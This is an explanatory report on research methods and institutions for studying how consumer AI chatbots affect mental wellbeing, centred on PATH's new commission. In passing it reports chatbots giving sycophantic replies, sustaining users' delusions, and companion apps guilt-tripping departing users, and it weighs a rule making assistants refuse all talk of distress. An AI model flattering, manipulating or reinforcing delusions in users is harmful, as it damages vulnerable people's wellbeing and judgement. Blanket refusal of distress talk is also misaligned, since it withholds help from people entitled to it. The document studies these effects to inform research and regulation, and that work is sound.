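One way to get around the problem of control groups is to have people who already use AI stop using it. This approach will become more useful as people who have never used AI get harder to find. Zhao and colleagues paid Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. Of the people in the two-week group who completed the trial, 81% complied fully.

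Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

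This trial is stronger evidence than a survey would be that everyday AI use can make people a little lonelier, but it is far from conclusive. The researchers had planned it to detect effects of at least 0.3, three times what they found. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who seek support, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. A similar trial with people in distress would be more relevant to PATH's question, but it might take away the only help some of them have.

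Researchers can also encourage people to use a chatbot without requiring it. Suppose they invite a random half of the people on a waiting list to try one, and 60% of those invited use it, compared with 30% of the others. If the invited group's average depression score improves by 0.6 points more, the effect on the people whose use changed is

0.6 / (0.60 − 0.30) = 2 points

This design allows chatbot use in the control group, but it assumes that the invitation has no other effect, such as making people feel looked after. It also needs about 11 times (1/0.3²) as many participants as a trial in which everyone complies.

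Even firm instructions only partly change behaviour. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, researchers told participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people assigned personal topics and 9.6% among those who could talk about anything. People who confide in a chatbot because researchers told them to may also benefit more or less than people who choose to.

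Monitoring can change what people write, so in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the researchers waited until the end to ask for permission to read participants' conversations with Replika. But for security, they had also told participants not to disclose anything sensitive, which makes the trial a poor guide to what happens when someone confides in a companion app.

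### Staggered releases

Companies often release a new feature to some users before others. If they choose the first group at random, the release becomes a randomised trial with a very large sample. For example, OpenAI could have offered Trusted Contact, its feature for alerting a friend in a crisis, to a random half of its users a few months early. Researchers would then compare everyone who got the early offer with everyone who did not. Comparing only the people who turned the feature on would be misleading, because they may be more worried about themselves, or have closer friends, than people who ignored it.

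Even a company this size might not be able to detect the feature's effect on suicide. If 2% of users turned the feature on, their risk of suicide was average, and the feature halved it, the suicide rate among everyone offered the feature would fall by only 1%. Detecting that fall within a year would take about 3.5 billion people. The company would have to measure something closer to the feature's purpose, such as whether users in crisis spoke to the person they had named.

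Chat logs alone would not show that, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died. Researchers would need to survey users or check other records. A staggered release also tests only the new feature, since both groups already have the chatbot. If a company runs the experiment without asking users, people in distress may become research subjects without knowing it.

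### Donated conversations

Users can download their conversations and give them to researchers, even if the company refuses to share them. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) uses 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the US, UK and Canada, who also completed a depression questionnaire. Participants with at least moderate symptoms used ChatGPT more between 11pm and 5am than the others did, and 5.7% of their conversations concerned mental health, compared with 3.1% among the others.

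The logs also contain the chatbot's replies, which people may not remember accurately. In conversations about health or mental health, ChatGPT suggested professional help about as often to people with more symptoms (16.9% of the time) as to the rest (16.0%). But the questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while the conversations went back further, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone's depression better or worse.

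The researchers also could not reliably identify people with depressive symptoms from their writing. Given one participant above the threshold and one below, their best model ranked the right person higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that screened its users with such a model would misclassify many of them.

People who donate their conversations differ from people who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who shared their logs tended to have lower wellbeing and disclose more to the chatbot than those who declined, but they used it less intensively. A simple average of their logs would therefore exaggerate distress and understate heavy use. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically, which works only if they correctly modelled why people donate.

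Selection bias is much stronger when researchers ask for cases of harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Mills Rodrigo puts the total at nearly 400,000 messages. The researchers concluded from them that a person may introduce a delusion and the chatbot may then keep it going. The finding helps explain how a spiral develops, but a sample chosen for harm cannot show how often spirals happen.

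The most useful donated chat histories for a global commission may come from countries that other studies neglect. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used complete ChatGPT histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom the researchers recruited and paid through an online work platform. People who do paid tasks online are not typical of any of these countries, and someone short of money may feel less free to refuse. But unlike a translated benchmark, their histories show what they actually asked and how ChatGPT replied.

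Even with names removed, a history that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may be enough to identify someone. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its donated histories. Researchers can reduce it by stripping out personal details before the file leaves the donor's computer, as in the health advice study, and by letting donors delete conversations first. But a friend whose affair or suicide attempt appears in the history has no say in whether the donor shares it.

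Companies can invite their own users to take part in studies, which is cheaper and gives larger samples. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied safety in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, from users who had agreed to share data for research. But four of the researchers worked for the company that makes Ash. The results would be more convincing if outsiders chose the sample and checked the analysis.

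### Health records and reports of harm

Researchers can seldom tell from conversations whether a person later went into hospital, started medication or died. Health records often contain this information, and researchers can follow them for years without further surveys. Trial participants could consent to this at the start, so researchers could still learn what happened to those who dropped out.

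The Danish search of psychiatric patients' notes had access to medical records but not chat histories. A better study would ask volunteers for their chat histories and permission to link them to their medical records. With 100,000 volunteers at average risk, researchers would expect about nine suicides a year. They could examine each case, but there would be too few to detect a modest change in the rate. They would learn more about common outcomes, such as a first antidepressant prescription. Without randomisation, however, they could not separate a chatbot's effects from the effects of whatever led people to use it.

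Joining the two kinds of record creates a file that could seriously harm someone if it leaked. It would be safer for a trusted body to match the records inside a secure system and let researchers take out only totals. The matched records would still mostly miss people who never see a doctor, for whom a chatbot may matter most.

Medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and a cluster of similar reports can prompt a proper study. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, informally collects similar reports about chatbots. It has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries, according to Mills Rodrigo. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, says only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy. If that share is roughly typical, a trial that recruits people looking for mental health support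 will miss most of these cases.

The number of reports cannot be used to estimate risk, because the share of cases that reach the project is unknown. If it hears about one case in ten, there have been 4,500 cases, and if one in 1,000, there have been 450,000. News coverage can also double the number of reports in a month when the product has not changed. A more formal reporting system would help most if each report gave the product, the date and the model version, so that a regulator could see whether reports rose after an update.

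### Testing each new model

Researchers can put a new model through thousands of simulated conversations within days of its release, as Transluce has done with 77 model versions. These tests can keep up with new releases, while trials are too slow, but they measure only what a chatbot writes, not how it affects the person reading it.

Donated conversations can make the tests more realistic. *Remembering Is Not Enough* based its simulated users on real people's histories and added invented crises, so nobody had to go through a crisis for the study. Because these simulated users have a past, researchers can use them to check whether a chatbot follows up on something a person disclosed weeks earlier.

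Because models change, the best approach is probably to combine these tests with trials of particular behaviours. Cheng and colleagues randomised whether people got sycophantic replies, and found that such replies made people less willing to repair a conflict. That result doesn't depend on any one product, so if a new model is more sycophantic than the last, researchers have reason to worry before anyone runs a trial of it. They would still need to repeat the trials occasionally, because flattery from a more capable model may affect people differently.

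### Who can see the data

The American Psychological Association wants lawmakers to give independent researchers the right to access company data. The European Union has such a law, the Digital Services Act. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include serious harm to mental wellbeing, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

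On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest part of this law, a first for an AI chatbot, as Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to users' mental wellbeing, and researchers will be able to request its data. The process works as follows:

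1. The researcher applies to the digital regulator in their own EU country or to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for ChatGPT. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge.
2. The Irish regulator decides whether to send OpenAI a formal request, normally within 80 working days of the application.
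3. OpenAI can ask for changes if it gives reasons, for example that the data doesn't exist. Commercial concerns are not automatic grounds for refusal.
4. The researcher receives the data or analyses it in a secure system without taking a copy.

It isn't clear that this will cover conversations relevant to mental wellbeing. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use it to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that its chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators disagree, researchers could get a right to data about searches but not about other conversations.

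The law's record so far is also discouraging. When Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* appeared in 2026, the Irish regulator had not sent any company a request on a researcher's behalf, and had reportedly rejected one application. A separate right covers data already public. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, report that the social network X accepted only 4.7% of requests for such data, and that a Berlin court had to order it to give one group access. Companies may well resist harder when the data is private.

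Researchers will have to make narrow requests, because Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* specifies that data must be limited in scope and proportionate to the purpose. A request for every conversation about depression would probably fail, but one for weekly counts of crisis conversations before and after a safety update would have a better chance. The law explicitly covers research on whether a company's safety measures work, which could include studies of data from a past staggered release. However, it doesn't give researchers the power to make a company run an experiment.

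Voluntary access, like Transluce's access to consumer apps, can be quicker. But a company that grants it can choose whom to admit, and may not invite its harshest critics back.

Under EU data protection law, users can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to obtain and donate their conversations, so the researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission. This may be the most dependable way to get real conversations from Europe, though it yields only the data of people willing to share it. The EU's rules for approved researchers cover only risks within the EU, so researchers can't use them to study risks in Kenya or India. The researchers who gathered chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan relied on ChatGPT's export feature.

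## What a commission can and cannot do

For health charities and medical journals, a commission is usually a temporary group that studies a question and publishes recommendations. It has no legal powers. PATH's commission could recommend every study described above, but could not make OpenAI release a feature in random order or hand over its records.

The name "commission" can mislead because some commissions have authority. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act. Others only advise, but a regulator expects their advice. One of these is the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, set up in September 2025. In *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), BACP welcomes a report from this commission.

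### What each kind of body can do

| Body | Can compel | Can pay for | Can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | Nothing | Whatever its backers fund | What to recommend |
| Regulator | Evidence and harm reports from companies its laws cover | Mostly its own work | Whether those companies may sell a product |
| Statutory inquiry | Witnesses and documents | Its own investigation | What happened, and what to recommend |
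| Research funder | Only what its grant contracts require | Studies | Who gets the money |
| Company advisory council | Nothing | Usually nothing | What to advise |

A statutory inquiry is an investigation a government sets up under a law. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can order people to testify and produce documents, but cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Such an inquiry could uncover facts about a death that a family might otherwise learn only by suing. Its powers largely apply only within the UK, though, and most of the companies with the largest chatbots are American.

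A funder such as Wellcome can pay for a study and require the researchers to publish the results, although it can't force a company to do anything. PATH has not announced any research grants through its commission. Without them, the commission will have to rely on PATH's own research or persuade someone else to fund studies.

A company's advisory council is closest to the product and has the least independence. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces a group of researchers who meet regularly with the company's staff. Some of them had already helped the company choose which parental controls to build first, and their comments shaped the messages that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI stays in charge, stating in the announcement that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

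The council's limits became clear in January 2026, when OpenAI briefed it on a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the members unanimously opposed it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the company kept working on it despite warnings from all eight advisers.

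OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March after pushback from staff, investors and advisors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's age check also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If all of them had gone through the check, it would have let in about 12 million. So it is hard to say how much the council's advice mattered.

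Still, the council heard about the feature before its release, which an outside commission seldom would. But the public learned of the council's objection through a leak to a newspaper, while a commission that publishes its own reports can tell the public directly.

### Other groups working on the problem

PATH's commission joins several groups with overlapping aims.

| Group | Members | Scope | Evidence | Output |
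|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH's commission | Not public | Consumer AI and mental wellbeing, worldwide | Not public | Not public |
| Mind's commission | Board of ten | Help-seeking, safety and inequality | Two calls for evidence, events and expert advice | Final report due July 2027 |
| AI Psychological Research Coalition | Academics and campaign groups | Psychological effects of everyday AI use | Published research, with shared infrastructure planned | Research agenda and a continually updated literature review |
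| OpenAI's council | Outside experts chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI's products | Briefings and meetings with staff | Advice to the company |
| Lancet Psychiatry Commission | International academics and policy experts | Problematic internet use | Published research and written submissions | Journal report, November 2026 |

None of the five has announced a right to examine companies' chat records. Even the published description of OpenAI's council, which meets with the company's teams, includes no such right.

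Mind has said the most about its plans. Mind (2026) announced its commission in February, arguing that regulators and researchers were already doing a lot, but that nobody had put people with mental health problems at the centre of the work. Mind's *Mental Health in the Age of AI commission* names the board, which includes a psychiatrist, a researcher with lived experience, a member of the House of Lords and Mind's own chief executive. An interim report is due in January 2027, and a People's Assembly will follow the final report. Digital Health's *Mind to tackle AI mental health concerns with new commission* describes the commission as a platform outside "regulatory machinery and commercial interests".

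A call for evidence suits Mind's purpose because people can describe problems that no researcher thought to ask about. Like any collection of volunteered cases, it can't show how common those problems are.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition mixes research with campaigning. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the psychologist Zak Stein founded it with a University of North Carolina research centre and three organisations, including the Center for Humane Technology and Fairplay for Kids. The coalition describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) lists psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups among those at its first conference, in October 2026.

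The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) lists seven areas that participants agreed need urgent research: mental illness, including crises and deaths; thinking and learning; relationships; emotions and identity; overreliance; information; and child development. Its full title includes "AI's Psychological Harms", and none of the seven headings mentions benefits, although research under several of them could find some. PATH's question is more open because it covers what the tools do as well as what risks they pose. That could make PATH's findings more persuasive to people who don't already believe that chatbots are dangerous.

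The Lancet Psychiatry Commission was a more traditional academic project. *Global action on problematic usage of the internet* (Fineberg, Demetrovics and colleagues, 2024) announced it with 13 named authors, a statement of aims, and plans for an advisory group of people harmed by internet use. The paper also disclosed the authors' financial interests, so readers could take them into account from the start. One author had received research support from a casino, and another's university had received donations from gambling operators, which matters because the commission's subject included online gambling.

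The commission's report came out in November 2026. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, it concluded that governments have enough evidence to replace the industry's self-regulation with binding rules, like those for alcohol, tobacco and gambling. The commission wants companies to be legally responsible for harm from designs that keep people online, such as endless scrolling. Euronews' *‘Problematic internet use’ is a growing health concern, experts warn* (2026) also reports this call for stricter regulation.

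Some of the commission's numbers are less firm than its recommendations. It estimated that problematic use would cost Britain £10 billion to £12 billion a year if 5% of the population were affected, or roughly £3,000 to £3,500 for each affected person. The 5% is an assumption, and newspapers tend to leave out such conditions when they repeat large cost estimates. News.at's *Lancet-Kommission fordert Regeln gegen digitale Suchtfallen* reports that the authors acknowledge uncertainty in the figures. It adds that it is mostly unclear whether heavy use causes the physical and school problems that accompany it or results from them.

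HeadTopics' *The Lancet Psychiatry Commission Warns Problematic Internet Use Is Urgent Public Health* reports that Brendan Kelly, a psychiatrist at Trinity College Dublin, warned against turning social, educational and commercial problems into medical ones. He suggested paying more attention to consumer protection and the responsibilities of companies. PATH should take this seriously, because a health organisation may look for health solutions by default. If a companion app makes users feel guilty for leaving, a consumer protection agency may be better placed to stop it than a doctor.

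### The workshop supported by the WHO

The most wide-ranging recommendations came from an online workshop on 29 January 2026. The digital ethics centre at Delft University of Technology organised it with support from the World Health Organization. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) gives three:

1. Governments, health systems and industry should recognise generative AI use as a public mental health concern. Their response should cover all generative AI, including products that nobody designed for mental health.
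2. People who assess and monitor AI systems should include the effects on mental health, both short-term and long-term.
3. Developers should design mental health tools together with specialists and people with lived experience, including young people, and adapt them to different languages and cultures.

The first recommendation avoids the problem of intended purpose, since it applies to ChatGPT as much as to a therapy app. The organisers' account, Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being*, calls generative AI use a "risk", while the WHO calls it a "concern". The WHO's word is better because it doesn't imply that the overall effect is bad.

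Mondai also gives more detail on what to monitor: social connectedness, depressive symptoms, emotional dependence, and whether a chatbot properly refers people in a crisis to clinicians. This list would be a reasonable first draft of outcomes for PATH's commission. Caroline Figueroa of Delft said that researchers still need to agree on how to measure whether these tools help or harm young people.

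Claudi Bockting, a clinical psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, called for independent funding to test chatbots' effects on mental health around the world, but the workshop had no funding to offer. Its recommendations are not binding, and the WHO's support for the event doesn't make them official WHO guidance. The organisers intend them to inform a roadmap for bodies such as the WHO, which is separately building a consortium of research centres to help its member states adopt AI responsibly.

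### What earlier commissions changed

The closest precedent for PATH's project is the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international group that reported in 1990 and was also concerned with a gap in research. It estimated that only about 5% of the $30 billion the world spent on health research in 1986 went to the health problems of developing countries, where 93% of the years of life lost to early death occurred.

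Campaigners later turned that comparison into the "10/90 gap", the claim that less than 10% of research money went to 90% of the world's health problems. The report led to a new organisation, the Council on Health Research for Development, in 1993, and other groups began to track where research money went. The commission also asked developing countries to spend at least 2% of their national health budgets on research, but few have done so.

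The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery, which reported in April 2015, had more effect on standards. It estimated that five billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery and proposed six indicators for countries to track. The World Bank added four of them to its main collection of development statistics. Several countries, including Zambia and Tanzania, wrote national surgical plans, but many such plans lacked secure funding.

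A commission can easily get too much credit for a policy that follows its report. The World Health Assembly passed a resolution on emergency and essential surgery in May 2015, a month after the surgery report, but the WHO's executive board had already considered a draft in January.

Victoria's royal commission on mental health led to changes in the law. It could compel evidence, and before it began, the state's premier had promised to carry out every recommendation. After its final report in 2021, the state passed a new mental health act and introduced a payroll levy to pay for services. The royal commission also recommended an independent commission to hold the government accountable and track its progress on the reforms. The Victorian Department of Health's *Recommendation 44* marks this proposal as "delivered", which means that the new commission exists but doesn't show whether patients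 get better care.

The surgery commission is a better guide than Victoria's to what PATH's commission can achieve. No government has promised to act on its recommendations, but researchers and statistical agencies can adopt a useful measure without a new law. Chatbot trials still have no standard way to measure whether people reach human care. If PATH's commission proposed one and persuaded journals and funders to expect it, later trials would be easier to compare.

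### Is another commission worthwhile?

People who accept that the evidence is poor may still doubt that another commission is the right response. Besides the groups already described, the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology launched a working group on AI in mental health in October 2026. According to UA.News' *Europe launches AI in mental health group*, it has 19 experts and a three-year plan, and its tasks include cataloguing the researchers, regulators and projects in the field. The same specialists may spend time giving similar advice to half a dozen groups when they could be working on a trial.

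Even a large number of reviews can miss the main problem. Beyond Blue, an Australian mental health charity, told a government inquiry that existing reviews of AI regulation had not covered the potential harm from the public's use of chatbots for mental health support. The MHRA's commission covers healthcare, and the European group's experts come from Europe and the United States. PATH works in more than 70 countries, many of which have hardly any studies of consumer AI. A commission would fill a gap by producing evidence from those countries, but not by publishing another general list of research priorities.

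Speed is a harder problem. The Lancet Psychiatry Commission took 25 months from its announcement to its report. OpenAI announced its adult mode, delayed it twice and abandoned it, all within five months. A commission working at the Lancet's pace could report on a feature long after the company had withdrawn it.

PATH's commission could publish its findings in stages, as Mind plans to, or continually update a review, as the coalition has promised. It could also concentrate on questions that will still matter after current models are replaced, such as which harms companies should report and to whom. None of these approaches would let it warn the public about a faulty update within days, which regulators and independent testers are better suited to do.

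A commission may also come to depend on the companies it studies, since they have the records and a great deal of money. Leibowicz and Saltz argue for collaboration that includes technology companies. Leibowicz works for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies, so both her experience of working with companies and her employer's connection to them are relevant when judging that argument. Refusing all contact would protect a commission's reputation but leave it relying on surveys and donated conversations.

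Taking a company's data is easier to defend than taking its money, provided that the company can't choose the questions or block publication. The commission could publish its agreements so that outsiders can check the terms, and Transluce, the nonprofit that tested 77 model versions, has already released a template. Declaring interests also helps, though it doesn't remove them. At the FDA's meeting on mental health devices, the presentation on Slingshot AI's Ash disclosed that the company had supported the research and that the presenter received a salary and held equity there, so the audience knew to look for independent confirmation.

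### Can a call for evidence become an excuse?

The most serious objection is that a commission that keeps asking for more evidence may help companies delay regulation. The tobacco industry set a precedent in 1954, when American companies set up a committee to fund research on smoking and health. For decades afterward, the industry insisted that the question was still open. Almeida (2026) reports in *Beyond screen time* that international researchers now accuse technology companies of using the "tobacco industry playbook" to resist regulation of digital media.

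If the commission honestly says that "more research is needed," a company could quote that as a reason to do nothing. PATH itself is not a technology company, and nothing suggests that it wants delay.

Whether waiting for evidence favours the company depends on whether people can use the product during the wait. OpenAI now says it will wait for long-term research before deciding on its adult mode, and the feature stays off in the meantime. Companion apps and assistants are already on sale, so people keep using them while researchers study them.

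A simple calculation can help decide when to act first. Suppose that a rule would prevent an amount of harm h each year if a product feature is harmful, and would cost users an amount c each year if it isn't. If the probability that the feature is harmful is p, then acting now is better on average when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (h + c)

A rule that stops companion apps from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye would take almost nothing from users if the tactic turned out to be harmless. With invented numbers, let h be the harm the rule prevents if the tactic is harmful, and c what users lose if it is not. If h is 100 and c is 2, the rule is worth having once the chance of harm exceeds about 2%. A rule that made assistants refuse all talk of distress could take away some people's only source of help. If c is 150 for that rule and h is still 100, the chance of harm would have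 to exceed 60%. The calculation assumes that the government can drop the rule later and that researchers can still study the question while it is in force.

The commission can therefore best answer the objection by separating the steps governments and companies should take now from those that should wait for a particular study. APA (2025), the American Psychological Association's advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, shows that advice need not wait, since it based its recommendations on "the scientific evidence to date". The commission's critics will have a point if it publishes many unanswered questions and no immediate recommendations.

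### Signs that it is working

Outsiders could judge the commission's progress by a few things that are easy to check.

| Sign | What it would tell outsiders | Public in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Which products, people and outcomes it covers | Only a short statement of its aim |
| Members and their interests | Who decides, and what they might gain | No |
| Funders | Who pays, and on what conditions | No |
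| Data agreements | What researchers can see, and whether companies can block publication | No |
| New studies | Whether it is producing evidence or only reviewing it | No |
| Adoption by regulators or funders | Whether anyone acts on its advice | No |

A commission that began in November could hardly have produced a study by December, so the last two entries can't be used to judge its quality. But PATH could publish the information in the first three at any time. The Lancet Psychiatry Commission named its authors and their interests in its first announcement.

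Terms of reference would have to make PATH's stated aim more specific. They could borrow from the American Psychological Association's advisory, which covers generative AI chatbots and wellness apps that people use for mental health support, whether or not their makers intended that use. They should also settle whether the commission will study children, and whether it will pay for research or only recommend it.

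New studies would be stronger evidence of success than a report, especially if they came from countries with little research or measured something earlier trials had missed. It would help if the commission registered its questions before seeing any results and published the answers even when they disappointed a partner.

South Africa's regulator is the obvious candidate to adopt the commission's advice, because PATH is already working with it on CARE MH, the framework for evaluating AI in mental health. For the same reason, its adoption would be fairly weak evidence that the advice had persuaded anyone new. It would be stronger evidence if a regulator with no ties to PATH changed what it asks of companies and cited the commission's work as the reason.
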